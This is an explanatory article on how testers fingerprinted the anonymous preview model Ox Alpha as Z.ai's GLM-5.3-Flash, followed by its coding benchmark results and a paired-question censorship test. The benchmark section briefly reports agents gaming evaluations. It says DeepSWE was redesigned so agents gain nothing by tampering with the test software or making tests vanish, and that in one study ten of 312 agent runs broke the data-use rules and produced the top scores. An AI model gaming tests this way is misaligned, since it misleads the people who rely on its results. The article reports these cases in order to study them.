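In the post's invented example, "Hello" uses 2,014 tokens and "Hello elephant" uses 2,018, so "elephant" takes four. The hidden text adds the same number of tokens both times, so subtracting one count from the other removes it. The result can be slightly off if the end of the base prompt and the start of the probe merge into one token. A line break between them usually prevents this.

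The tester then runs the same strings through published vocabularies and looks for one that gives the same token counts. The Pony Alpha test used 17 strings. The older GLM-4 vocabulary matched on 16 of them, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 11, and DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 on 10 each. The choice of strings matters a great deal, because six of the 17, including a plain English sentence, gave the same count in all four vocabularies and so could not help distinguish between them. On the other 11, GLM-4 matched ten times, Qwen2.5 five times and the other two four times each.

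Better probes use emoji, rare scripts, long runs of digits or a developer's own control markers. GLM prompts begin with two control markers, which together took two tokens in Pony Alpha and in GLM-4's vocabulary. The other three vocabularies encoded the pair as ordinary text, which took six to eight tokens.

Digits work well because some vocabularies store them one at a time and others in groups. In an early test of Ox Alpha, one digit probe took 98 tokens with DeepSeek and exactly 29 with both Ox Alpha and GLM. That match was useful because the possible counts for the string varied widely. GLM doesn't always use fewer tokens than DeepSeek. A 15-digit number in the Pony Alpha test took nine tokens with GLM-4 and five with DeepSeek-V3.

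### The match with GLM-5's vocabulary

The digit probe was one of 11 that an unnamed user had run on ten models by 21 August. That evening, Ifeng reported that Ox Alpha matched GLM on all 11 and matched no other maker's model on more than four.

That is unlikely to be a coincidence. If an unrelated vocabulary had an independent 4-in-11 chance of matching on each probe, its chance of matching on all 11 would be (4/11)^11, or about 1 in 68,000. The true chance is higher because the probes aren't independent: two vocabularies that agree on one Korean string will probably agree on the next.

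GLM's vocabulary probably changed a little between GLM-4 and GLM-5, as the blogger suspected after testing Pony Alpha, which turned out to be GLM-5. The only mismatch with GLM-4 was a string of three animal emoji, which took seven tokens instead of nine.

On 24 August, CTGT reported an exact match with the GLM-5 vocabulary on all 11 of its probes, which included Thai, Korean, Arabic, emoji and isolated Chinese characters. The unnamed user's test three days earlier had the same number of probes and the same perfect score. CTGT may have repeated that test or come up with a similar one by itself, so it is safer not to count the two as independent.

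Jonathan Turner reported a further test, of 50 strings, in an article he posted on X on 25 August. Tabbit's *Jonathan Turner* (2026), a summary by the maker of an AI web browser, says that Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on all 50. Xiaomi's MiMo matched on 18, Google's Gemini on 11, and DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi on nine each. Even at MiMo's rate, the same calculation puts the chance of matching on all 50 at about 1 in 10^22. Turner took the measurements from other people without rerunning them, and Tabbit did not recheck them.

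These tests all measured the same trait, how the model's tokenizer splits text, so it hardly matters whether they overlapped. A tokenizer always splits the same text in the same way, so repeating a test protects against typing errors and badly chosen strings but adds no evidence about who owns the model.

That trait is also easy to copy. Anyone can download GLM-5's vocabulary, a file of about 20 megabytes, from Hugging Face's *GLM-5 / tokenizer.json*. The file *glm-5.1 / tokenizer.json*, in another user's collection on the site, has the same SHA-256 hash, a number computed from a file's contents, so the two files are identical. A company that wanted to build on GLM-5 would more likely have taken its weights as well and trained them further, as Writer did with GLM-5.2. The resulting model would normally keep the vocabulary and pass every token test.

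In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences examined how far such counts can be trusted. Chen sent the same 30 texts to pairs of models in three rounds. For each text, Chen subtracted one model's count from the other's, then scored the pair by the share of texts with the most common difference. A score of 1 means that the two models split every text into tokens the same way, apart from a fixed amount of hidden text. GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.2 scored 1 in all three rounds, while six pairs of unrelated models averaged between 0.27 and 0.53.

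Chen used 12 such pairs to set a cut-off of 0.725, which perfectly separated related from unrelated models. Chen then tested it on 12 new pairs, but only six gave enough data, mostly because services limited requests or left out the token count. Four of the six pairs were related, and two of those fell below the cut-off. Recent versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro scored 0.43, although they share a family name.

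A perfect match is therefore good evidence that two models share a vocabulary and wrap requests in the same way, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that they are unrelated. Chen also points out that a gateway, a service that passes requests along, could rewrite the counts. Someone could have made a different model look like GLM by running each prompt through GLM's public tokenizer and reporting the resulting token count. Nobody found any sign of this with Ox Alpha, but token counts alone could not have revealed it.

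### Error messages from the servers

Error messages can help identify a model's operator because they come from the software around the model. Each message in a chat request has a role, a label that shows whether the operator, the user or the model wrote it. CTGT found that when a request to Ox Alpha had an invalid role, the server returned the same error about incorrect role information that Z.ai's own servers return.

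The error contained the code 1214. Most web services use a standard set of codes, such as 400 for a bad request, but 1214 belongs to Z.ai's own numbering. The company's documentation page *Errors* defines it as an invalid parameter. Testers also got the code 1210 from Ox Alpha, and the same page lists it for an invalid request to the interface.

An error also exposed the name of a Java class, a component of a program written in Java. The name used the same wording as the interface specification on BigModel, Z.ai's Chinese developer platform, which has addresses containing "/paas/v4" and a request type named ChatCompletionRequest. The request type's name is weak evidence by itself, because many companies imitate OpenAI's interface and use similar names. But Turner wrote that the errors matched those of the public GLM-5.3 service byte for byte, which would be unlikely if the two programs had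 been written separately.

A control test showed that the error message came from Z.ai's service rather than from GLM models in general. The same kind of faulty request, sent to GLM-5.2 on another company's servers, produced a different error.

The error codes were the best evidence about the operator. They also addressed the main weakness of the token counts, because an outside company that had built on GLM-5 and served the result itself would have had no reason to reproduce Z.ai's private error codes. Tabbit notes that Z.ai could in principle have been hosting someone else's model. But that customer would have had to build on a GLM model, rent Z.ai's servers to run it, and give away an enormous amount of computing anonymously. A much simpler explanation was that Z.ai was testing its own model.

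### Settings, video and writing style

OpenRouter publishes the settings that users can change for each model. The Ifeng report noted that Ox Alpha had almost the same restricted list as GLM-5.3, while earlier GLM models had a longer one. GLM-5.3's list had changed only two days before Ox Alpha appeared. The timing is hard to explain as a coincidence, though an operator can copy a list of settings in minutes.

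One setting had a limit that CTGT found useful. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of the next token. The model gives each candidate token i a score z_i, and the server turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Ox Alpha accepted temperature settings only up to 1.0. Higher temperatures make a model's text more varied. CTGT took this limit to rule out Google, OpenAI and xAI, and it matched the range that Z.ai documents for its own models. Users also couldn't turn off Ox Alpha's reasoning, which fitted the GLM-5 series. But any operator can set a lower limit for a preview, so these restrictions are stronger evidence against the companies' usual services than against the companies themselves.

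The video test compared Ox Alpha with GLM-5V-Turbo, a Z.ai model that accepts images and video. A model typically reads a video by taking frames from it, dividing each into small patches and turning these into tokens. Developers differ in how many frames they take and how finely they divide them, so the same clip can produce different token totals in different models. According to Turner's article, four clips came to 296, 296, 884 and 1,064 tokens in both models, which suggests Z.ai had reused its video-processing component. However, four clips with only three different totals are a small sample, and a developer can reuse a video component in a quite different model.

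In Tabbit's *12-Prompt Stylometry Fingerprint Study* (2026), Kaiwen Du compared Ox Alpha's writing style with that of seven known models. Du gave all eight the same 12 prompts and measured 460 features of each answer, such as punctuation, short sequences of letters and the frequency of common words. One prompt failed because of rate limits. Ox Alpha's answer to each of the other 11 was closest to GLM-5.3's.

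The result was less decisive than it looks. GLM-5.3's average distance from Ox Alpha was 1.81 and GLM-5.2's was 1.94, but even the least similar model, MiniMax M3, was at only 2.04. The ranking also didn't fully match model families, since Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly closer to Ox Alpha than GLM-5 was. When Du tested the method on answers from the seven known models, it named the right one 72.7% of the time, far more than the 14% expected from guessing, but it still attributed more than a quarter of the answers to the wrong model.

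Du also resampled the 11 prompts 4,000 times, and GLM-5.3 was closest every time. This added no information, because GLM-5.3 was closest on every prompt and so had to be closest on average in any selection of them. New prompts would have tested the result, and Du had written 18 more but had not yet used them.

### How much each clue proved

The table puts the clues in order of how strongly they pointed to Z.ai as the maker.

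| Clue | What it established | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages | Z.ai's server software handled the requests | Z.ai hosting another company's model |
| Token counts | The model used GLM-5's vocabulary | Another company building on GLM-5 |
| Video token counts | Video processing like that of GLM-5V-Turbo | Reuse of one component, or chance in a small sample |
| Settings and temperature limit | A setup very like GLM-5.3's | Another operator choosing the same limits |
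| Writing style | Closer to GLM-5.3 than to six other models | Similar training data, or a closer match outside the list |
| Date of latest knowledge | Information up to about November 2025, as in GLM-5.3 | Many models trained at around that time |

The token counts are the strongest evidence of which vocabulary Ox Alpha used, since they matched GLM-5.3's on all 50 strings in the largest reported test. They rank second to the error messages here because the vocabulary is public, unlike Z.ai's server software. Together, the two were convincing because each made the main alternative explanation for the other unlikely. By 25 August there was little reasonable doubt that Z.ai was running a GLM model, and a strong case that it had also made the model.

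None of the clues identified the exact model. GLM-5.3 handled only text, and GLM-5V-Turbo had a context window of 200,000 tokens, about a fifth of Ox Alpha's. No published GLM model had both video input and a million-token window, so people in the industry guessed that Ox Alpha was an unreleased one being stress-tested, according to Ifeng. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, had said about three months earlier that such a model was coming.

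That guess was right. Yicai Global reported that GLM-5.3-Flash was the first natively multimodal model in the GLM-5 series, meaning that its developers had designed it from the start to take in more than text. But the fingerprints did not reveal its size. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* gives 743 billion weights for the base that GLM-5.3 shares with GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3-Flash has less than half as many. Du's style comparison could only pick GLM-5.3, because GLM-5.3-Flash was not yet available to compare with.

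### Why the other guesses failed

Microsoft became a leading guess on 22 August after someone claimed that Ox Alpha used cl100k_base, the vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens that OpenAI made for GPT-4. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* said that this weakened the theories of a Chinese origin and shifted speculation towards Microsoft's upcoming MAI 2.

The mistake is easy to make because Z.ai's researchers built GLM-4's vocabulary by adding Chinese and other tokens to cl100k_base, so the two give the same token counts on much ordinary English. A tester has to use text in other scripts to see the difference. CTGT's test used strings of this kind, and Ox Alpha matched GLM-5 on all of them. The Microsoft theory also didn't explain the Z.ai error codes.

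The case for Xiaomi rested mainly on the precedent of Hunter Alpha. Some people also thought they had found a tokenizer error typical of Xiaomi's MiMo 2.5 models. In the test that Turner reported, MiMo matched Ox Alpha on 18 of 50 strings, the highest score among the rival makers. The 32 strings on which they differed outweigh a shared tokenizer error.

Google was a reasonable suspect because its Gemini models also accept video and have very long context windows. But Gemini matched Ox Alpha on only 11 of the 50 strings, and Google's usual service allows temperatures above 1.0.

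A DeepSeek variant seemed possible too, because the company had just released an experimental version of V4-Flash that could read images. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* also cited the Hunter Alpha preview as a precedent for DeepSeek, although that model was Xiaomi's. It counted recent price rises for V4-Flash against the theory, since a company raising prices seems less likely to be giving away a similar model.

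DeepSeek's 98 tokens on the digit probe and nine matches out of 50 were also evidence that DeepSeek hadn't made Ox Alpha. This wasn't quite conclusive, because Chen's results show that DeepSeek's own models don't all match one another, and a new one could have had a new vocabulary. The exact match with GLM-5 was better evidence against DeepSeek than any mismatch with an existing DeepSeek model.

### Research on identifying hidden models

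Most research on this problem concerns a different kind of deception, in which a provider advertises one model and serves a cheaper one. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) recounts that in 2025 Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models with Meta's own weights and found that the output of 11 differed. LLMmap, a system from the same year, could recognise 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from their answers to eight specially written questions.

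The newer methods use ordinary questions. Bruckner asked 165 models for answers such as a random number, a favourite colour or an animal, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Models are bad at answering randomly. In 30 requests for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47. The full set of about 326,000 answers cost $34.44 to collect.

Bruckner then assigned each model to the family of the model whose answers were most similar to its own. This gave the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. The method did much better than average on the GLM family, assigning 10 of its 12 models correctly and never assigning another developer's model to it.

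However, this method would not have worked on Ox Alpha. Bruckner needed immediate answers and excluded models whose reasoning can't be turned off, because an answer given after reasoning comes from a different process.

Parikh left reasoning at each model's default setting, so that method could have handled Ox Alpha. It uses up to 96 requests such as "Name a smell", each for a one-word answer, and records how often each model gives each answer. To identify a hidden model, it adds up the following score over all the answers and picks the known model with the highest total:

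log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

Here n is the number of times the known model gave that answer before, N is the number of times it answered the question, and V is the number of different answers from all models, plus one. Suppose two models each answered a question eight times, and the first said "petrichor" six times while the second never did. If the hidden model says "petrichor", that multiplies the tester's earlier odds of the first model over the second by 6.1/0.1, or 61. The added 0.1 stops a single unexpected answer from ruling a model out.

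With 40 answers, this method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. But it always picks a model it already has data on. In August it could not have named GLM-5.3-Flash, which nobody outside Z.ai knew, and at best would have picked a closely related model. In Parikh's tests, adding a system prompt also lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points, even when the prompt was a single harmless sentence. Ox Alpha had a system prompt of unknown length.

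Parikh also used the method to check 96 OpenRouter endpoints for 13 open models, and 92 gave answers consistent with the model they advertised. One endpoint advertised as Llama 4 Maverick gave answers like those of Google's Gemma 4. It also identified itself as Gemma 4, and its prompts used exactly as many tokens as Gemma 4's. Parikh accepted that the model had been substituted because these separate traits agreed. Testers had reached their conclusion about Ox Alpha in the same way. Another endpoint, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, was identified as a Qwen model in one run, but the result changed in later runs, so Parikh left that case open.

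*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a comparison in which methods that rely on a model's output were generally less reliable than those that examine its weights, because the output varies from one run to the next and the weights don't. The origins of some models may therefore stay unresolved unless the maker discloses them or releases the weights. One such model is Palmyra X5, the predecessor of the model that Writer built on GLM-5.2. Bruckner and Parikh both found that its answers were closest to those of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, and in Bruckner's data the two were about as similar as two samples from the same model. Parikh cautions that similar answers do not prove that one model derives from the other. Writer presents Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a base for it.

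## Measuring how well it codes

On 21 August, the second day of the preview, the developer Ben Davis reported that Ox Alpha had scored 80% on ten tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents. A benchmark compares models by giving them the same tasks and marking their answers the same way. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the leaderboard that DeepSWE (2026) published on 20 June with 70%, so the free, anonymous model seemed to have beaten it by ten points.

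Ox Alpha scored about 63% in later runs on the full benchmark, which is still good. Tests by other researchers have since given a clearer idea of how capable the model is.

### How DeepSWE works

DeepSWE comes from Datacurve, a company that builds training data for coding models. It has 113 tasks across five programming languages and 91 active open-source projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects. Models learn from public code, so a model might otherwise remember a change that a project had already published. In *DeepSWE* (2026), a talk for Datacurve, Shi explained that the aim is to see whether an agent can make a substantial change when there is no published solution to find.

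Each task consists of a copy of a project and a written request to change it. The request is typically about 300 words long and the change about 700 lines, according to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026). The agent works alone in a container, an isolated environment with the project's software already installed and no internet access. When it finishes, it commits its changes (saves them to the project's history).

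A program called a verifier then runs tests that the agent has never had access to. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE* page, these tests check what the new code does, so a solution can pass whatever its internal names and structure. Each attempt either passes or fails. Running out of time counts as a failure, but a fault at the provider doesn't count.

DeepSWE's public leaderboard runs every model in the same simple harness, mini-swe-agent. A harness is the program that gives a model its tools and controls what text it receives. Each model attempts every task four times, and its score, pass@1, is the share of those attempts that pass.

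Version 1.1, from June 2026, keeps the same tasks but changes how the agents work and how the verifier marks them. According to the release note from DeepSWE (2026), the verifier now takes only the committed changes and tests them in a fresh container, so an agent gains nothing by tampering with the testing software in its own container. The verifier also records each test by name, so an agent can't pass by making a test disappear. Datacurve removed some unreliable tests too. Most scores moved by only a few points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%, so the version behind a score can matter.

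### From 80% to 63%

Davis's 80% came from eight successes in ten tasks. A later community run of all 113 tasks scored roughly 63%, or about 71 successes. After the reveal, Z.ai reported 63.4% on version 1.1.

The model need not have changed between these tests, because luck has a large effect on a sample of ten. A confidence interval shows how large. For a success rate p on n tasks, the Wilson interval runs between these two values:

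[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With z set to 1.96, intervals calculated this way contain the true success rate about 95% of the time. The interval is about 49 to 94% for 8 successes out of 10, and about 54 to 71% for 71 out of 113.

Davis's figure was too imprecise to rank Ox Alpha. The first range ran from below GPT-5.4's June score of 52% to more than 20 points above the leaderboard's top score. The figure was also compatible with the later result, since a model that solves 63% of tasks will solve at least eight of ten random tasks about 22% of the time.

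A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, objected to a similar comparison, of 65% with 80% on ten tasks. The commenter estimated that telling two such models apart would take about 140 tasks. The usual approximation for the number of tasks per model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 allows a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For success rates of 65% and 80%, the formula gives 135 tasks, more than DeepSWE contains. Fewer tasks are usually enough if both models attempt the same ones, because neither can then get an easier set by chance.

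A test with more tasks can still be a poor measure if the tasks are badly chosen. 0dev described a test in which Ox Alpha solved 48 of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark based on real bug reports. The Wilson interval for that result is a narrow 87 to 99%. But all 50 tasks came from two Python projects, Django and Sphinx, which appear so often in training data that the model had probably seen many of the answers.

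### Four attempts at each task

Datacurve publishes a record of every attempt, and Together AI's *GLM-5.3 vs. GLM-5.3 Flash on DeepSWE* (2026) analysed 448 by GLM-5.3-Flash. The average pass rate was 63.4%, the same as Z.ai's figure, so both figures may come from the same runs. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 39 tasks every time, failed 17 every time and had mixed results on the other 57.

It solved 85.0% of tasks at least once in up to four attempts. If every attempt had an independent 63.4% chance of success, that figure would be about 98%. It is lower because the model can't solve some tasks, however often it tries. For the same reason, 448 attempts at 113 tasks are less informative than one attempt at each of 448 different tasks. Together AI gives the score a margin of error of 4.1 points, which reflects variation between runs. Cuadron and Gupta put the error from having only 113 tasks at 9.1 points.

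Together AI also compared the model with the larger GLM-5.3:

| | GLM-5.3-Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved per attempt | 63.4% | 69.0% |
| Solved at least once in four attempts | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| Attempts that broke a working feature's test | 6.9% | 4.4% |
| Average cost per attempt | $0.24 | $3.99 |
| Average time per attempt | 26 minutes | 35 minutes |

The smaller model is less consistent, but so much cheaper that a second attempt costs very little. Together AI, which sells access to AI models, recommends trying GLM-5.3-Flash first and passing only its failures to GLM-5.3. It calculated that this would solve 80.9% of tasks at an average of $1.70 each. That average includes $0.24 for the first attempt at every task, plus $3.99 for each of the 36.6% that fail. The calculation assumes that the developer notices every failure, which is possible with DeepSWE's hidden tests, but a developer's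 own tests would probably miss some.

### Z.ai's other results

Z.ai published results from several other tests alongside DeepSWE, and GLM-5.3-Flash beat the older GLM-5.2 on all of those in this table. Except for DeepSWE, the scores for the larger GLM-5.3 come from its model card, *GLM-5.3*.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.3-Flash | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Substantial changes to software projects | 63.4 | 69.0 | 46.2 |
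| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Technical jobs in a terminal | 84.3 | – | 81.0 |
| AutomationBench | Office work across several apps | 48.8 | 48.2 | 26.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Hard academic questions | 55.3 | 62.5 | 54.7 |

The Terminal-Bench result is weak evidence of progress since GLM-5.2. The test has 89 tasks, so a lead of 3.3 points is about three tasks.

GLM-5.3-Flash improved much more on AutomationBench, where it nearly doubled GLM-5.2's score. In this test, from the software company Zapier, a model must complete business tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce by finding and calling each app's programming interface. A program then checks whether the right records have changed. The result suggests that Z.ai improved the model's use of tools in general as well as its coding.

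Z.ai also ran its in-house coding test, Z.ai Code Bench, in Anthropic's Claude Code. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 29.0 and Claude Opus 4.8 29.5. Qubrid's *GLM-5.3-Flash Benchmarks* (2026) points out that outsiders can't reproduce this test. This is the weakest evidence among Z.ai's results, since the company wrote the tasks, ran them and marked the answers.

The test settings were generous. AMAImedia's copy of the model card gives a six-hour limit for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench. On DeepSWE, the model could use 400,000 tokens of context, less than half of its full window. The in-house comparison with Opus 4.8 and the DeepSWE runs that Together AI analysed both used maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning. Choosing a lower effort to save time would probably lower the scores.

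The public DeepSWE leaderboard provides the one outside check on Z.ai's figures. Z.ai reported 46.2% for GLM-5.2, while the leaderboard listed 44%, with a margin of error of two points, so Z.ai's figure was too high only slightly, if at all.

### The Artificial Analysis score

At the release, Z.ai also cited a score of 57 on the Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many developers' models, produces the index. The average cost was $0.045 per task at the introductory half price, or about $0.09 at full price.

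In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 60, GPT-5.6 Sol 59, Kimi K3 57 and GLM-5.2 51. A small revision in August changed most scores by less than a point, so the July scores are still a fair comparison. GLM-5.3-Flash came within three points of the leader and, at full price, cost less than a third of GLM-5.2's $0.32 per task.

The current page, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash*, gives the model 28, against a median of 23 for comparable models. The score is lower than before because Artificial Analysis has replaced much of the index with harder tests, including a new version of Terminal-Bench, so old and new scores are on different scales. Coding, office work, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the new index, according to Artificial Analysis' methodology.

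GLM-5.3-Flash now costs $0.58 per task on the harder tests, more than six times the full-price figure from August. Its price per token is low, but it is slow, taking 42.7 minutes per task against a median of 13.8 for comparable models.

### Independent tests since September

Cuadron and Gupta, who work at Amazon, tested how models handle a long series of requests. They took 280 chains of 20 consecutive changes from the histories of 140 Python projects and asked ten models to make the changes in order. Each request started a new conversation, using the code left by the previous one. The models received no feedback on whether their earlier work was correct.

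At the end of a chain, GLM-5.3-Flash's code passed every hidden test in 51.1% of attempts, with a 95% interval of 45.1 to 57.0%. It completed 40.9% of chains without a failed request or broken test. Its success rate on single requests was 73.9%, so if failures were independent, it would complete 20 requests in a row only about 0.2% of the time. But failures cluster in certain chains, partly because models fail about twice as often when they build on code that is already broken.

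*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), another test from November, tested how well 16 agents could speed up 32 scientific programs without changing the results. The score is the average share of running time saved, so a program that runs twice as fast earns 50%. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 39.3% and came tenth. It made 11 of the 32 programs at least twice as fast, compared with 23 for the winner, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

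| Model | Chains completed (%) | Running time saved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7 | 59.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | – | 67.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2 | 47.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5 | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 39.7 |
| **GLM-5.3-Flash** | **51.1** | **39.3** |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3 | 49.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 42.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 34.0 |

Small gaps in this table mean little, especially in the last column, where each agent had only one attempt per task. OpenAI's models also ran in a different harness from the others in that test. Several of the test's researchers work at Tencent, whose Hy4 models came fifth and sixth.

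GLM-5.3-Flash matched its larger sibling in both tests, but it needed many steps. It made a median of 739 calls per chain, the most of any model, while Opus 5.5 made 216. It was also slow in a third test, described in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), in which agents rebuilt old software. Four of its 13 runs reached their three-hour limit, while no run by any other model reached its limit. The model's first runs produced no code, and the researchers had to correct the harness twice, so a poor first result can come from the surrounding software as well as the model.

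### Did it match the best closed models?

During the preview, some enthusiasts claimed that Ox Alpha was as good as Claude Fable 5, a closed model, meaning its weights aren't public. One Hacker News commenter dismissed this as social media hype. Another, who had used Ox Alpha almost non-stop for a couple of days, placed it between Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models. That user also saw it get stuck several times, once running the same command about a thousand times. A third left it running for 50 hours to convert a game from one programming language to another and was delighted with the result.

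The measurements suggest that the enthusiasts were exaggerating, but not wildly. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 63.4% on DeepSWE, against 70% for Fable 5, and 57 on the old Intelligence Index, against Fable 5's 60. The two models were practically level in Cuadron and Gupta's chains, where GLM-5.3-Flash also beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 12 points. That result is more convincing than the near-tie in Z.ai's own test.

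The models differed much more in cost than in ability. Fable 5 cost $21.63 per DeepSWE task in June, about 90 times as much as GLM-5.3-Flash in August. For a programmer with many routine tasks and good tests, the savings could easily outweigh a few points of accuracy.

Newer closed models are further ahead. Opus 5.5 completed about 16 percentage points more of the chains and saved 20 points more running time. The top DeepSWE score listed in LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* is 79.0%, which Meta reported for its Muse Wonder model in October. Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode in its separate index of coding agents that month, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. FrontierCode grades a code change on whether a project's maintainer would accept it, which is a stricter standard than passing tests because working code can still be too messy to keep.

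GLM-5.3-Flash is now a mid-ranking model that costs very little. It does about as well as GPT-6.1 Sol on long chains of ordinary requests, but clearly worse at speeding up programs.

### Testing a model on one's own code

A benchmark score is an average over other people's projects, so a team choosing a model should also test it on their own projects. Even then, a few runs can mislead. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and repeated each combination of agent and model 52 times. GLM-5.3 did better on average than GLM-5.3-Flash, but if each had been run only once, the smaller model would have won 28% of the time.

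The procedure below borrows from DeepSWE and from Cuadron and Gupta. It needs only a project with a history and some tests.

1. Choose about 30 past changes of different kinds and sizes before running any model. Each should come with tests that failed before the change and passed after it.

2. Restore the project to its state just before each change, and delete the later history and the new tests. Write a short request that mentions everything the tests will check.

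3. Give the same requests to the new model and to the one the team already uses. Keep the harness and time limit the same, and use the effort setting that the team would use in daily work. Start each attempt in a fresh container without access to the solution.

4. Copy only the changed code into a clean container. Run the hidden tests and all the project's older tests, and count the attempt as a failure if any of them fails.

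5. Note the time and cost of each attempt, including failed ones. Read some of the successful changes, starting with any that look surprisingly good. In the flight-delay study, ten of 312 runs broke the rules about which data they could use, and the seven highest scores were among them.

6. Count the tasks that only one of the models solved, and ignore those on which they had the same result.

Suppose the new model solves nine tasks that the old one fails, and the old one solves one that the new one fails. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the new model is probably better on this kind of work. A split of six to three would be no reason to switch, because equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time. The team could then add more tasks or choose the cheaper model.

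Before leaving the chosen model to work alone, the team should also try it on a few series of requests that build on one another, and run the tests after each request. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, telling the models when a request had failed and letting them try one repair raised the average share of completed series from 51% to 59%.

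## Testing what it will not say about Chinese politics

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism. A developer can comply by training the model to avoid certain subjects or by adding a filter to the service that runs it. Avoidance learned in training stays in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets it too.

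CTGT, the firm that had matched Ox Alpha's tokenizer to GLM-5's, also tested how the model handled such subjects while it was still anonymous.

### Pairing each sensitive question with a similar one

Counting how often a model refuses questions about Chinese politics misses what *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls "soft" censorship, in which a model replies but evades the question. The count can also include refusals that reflect general caution rather than censorship, because some models avoid discussing massacres and famines wherever they happened.

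CTGT's test, LineageEval, gives each sensitive question a control, a question of the same kind about another country. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, pair the 1989 Tiananmen killings with those in Gwangju, South Korea, in 1980, and Taiwan with Kosovo. Four AI models, from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, act as judges. Each scores every answer for censorship from 0 to 100, and the test averages their scores and subtracts:

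gap = score for the sensitive answer − score for the control answer

Yu and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Flash what caused the famine during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's industrialisation campaign. It attributed the famine to bad weather and poor farm management and declined to give a death toll. When asked about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine, it named Stalin and forced collectivisation and gave a death toll of three to five million. In this example, higher published scores mean more open answers. The first answer scored 35, 30, 40 and 8, and the second scored 72, 90, 90 and 74. Subtracting each answer's average from 100 gives censorship scores of about 72 and 19, a gap of 53 points. If the model had been equally vague about both famines, the gap would have been zero.

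The control questions also keep a weak model from being mistaken for a censored one. OpenAI's small GPT-OSS-20B scored 28 on the sensitive questions, against 16 for the larger GPT-OSS-120B. But it also scored 30 on the control questions, so it gave worse answers to both sets.

A control question about a democracy could produce a gap even in a model with no special caution about China. Constantin (2026), in *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns*, reported that a study by the Meta-funded Oversight Board found leading AI models twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive governments as other governments. CTGT's famine pair avoids this problem because both governments were repressive. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) instead used Western parallels, such as the Kent State shootings for Tiananmen. For 29 of its 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored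 only the question about China. The analysis left out the other three, two about COVID and one about censorship, as unsuitable for separating political avoidance from other causes.

### Seven subjects behind one score

LineageEval has 76 political pairs and another 76 about economic events. These are the average gaps on the political pairs:

| Model | Average gap | Pairs counted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45.45 | 76 |
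| Ox Alpha | 7.42 | 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.43 | 74 |

The Ox Alpha figure comes from CTGT's write-up as quoted by Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes short notes and did not rerun the test. The total of 75 matches The Next Web's report that seven topics accounted for nearly all of the score and the other 68 pairs for almost none, but the same report says Ox Alpha gave 76 sensitive answers. One pair probably lacked a usable score for its control, which would remove the pair from the average but leave the sensitive answer in the count. Yu and colleagues had similar losses with other models.

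Ox Alpha scored the same as GPT-OSS-120B on Xinjiang and Taiwan. Its answer on Xinjiang was detailed and cited sources that are controversial in China. But on Xi Jinping personally and the Communist Party's legitimacy at home, CTGT could not statistically distinguish Ox Alpha from V4 Flash, the most censored model it had tested.

The seven topics contributed 7.39 of the 7.42 points. If each topic was one pair, their average gap was 7.39 × 75 / 7, or about 79 points, while the other 68 pairs averaged almost zero. No pair had a gap between 25 and 50 points. Ox Alpha either answered much as it would about another country or avoided the subject almost completely.

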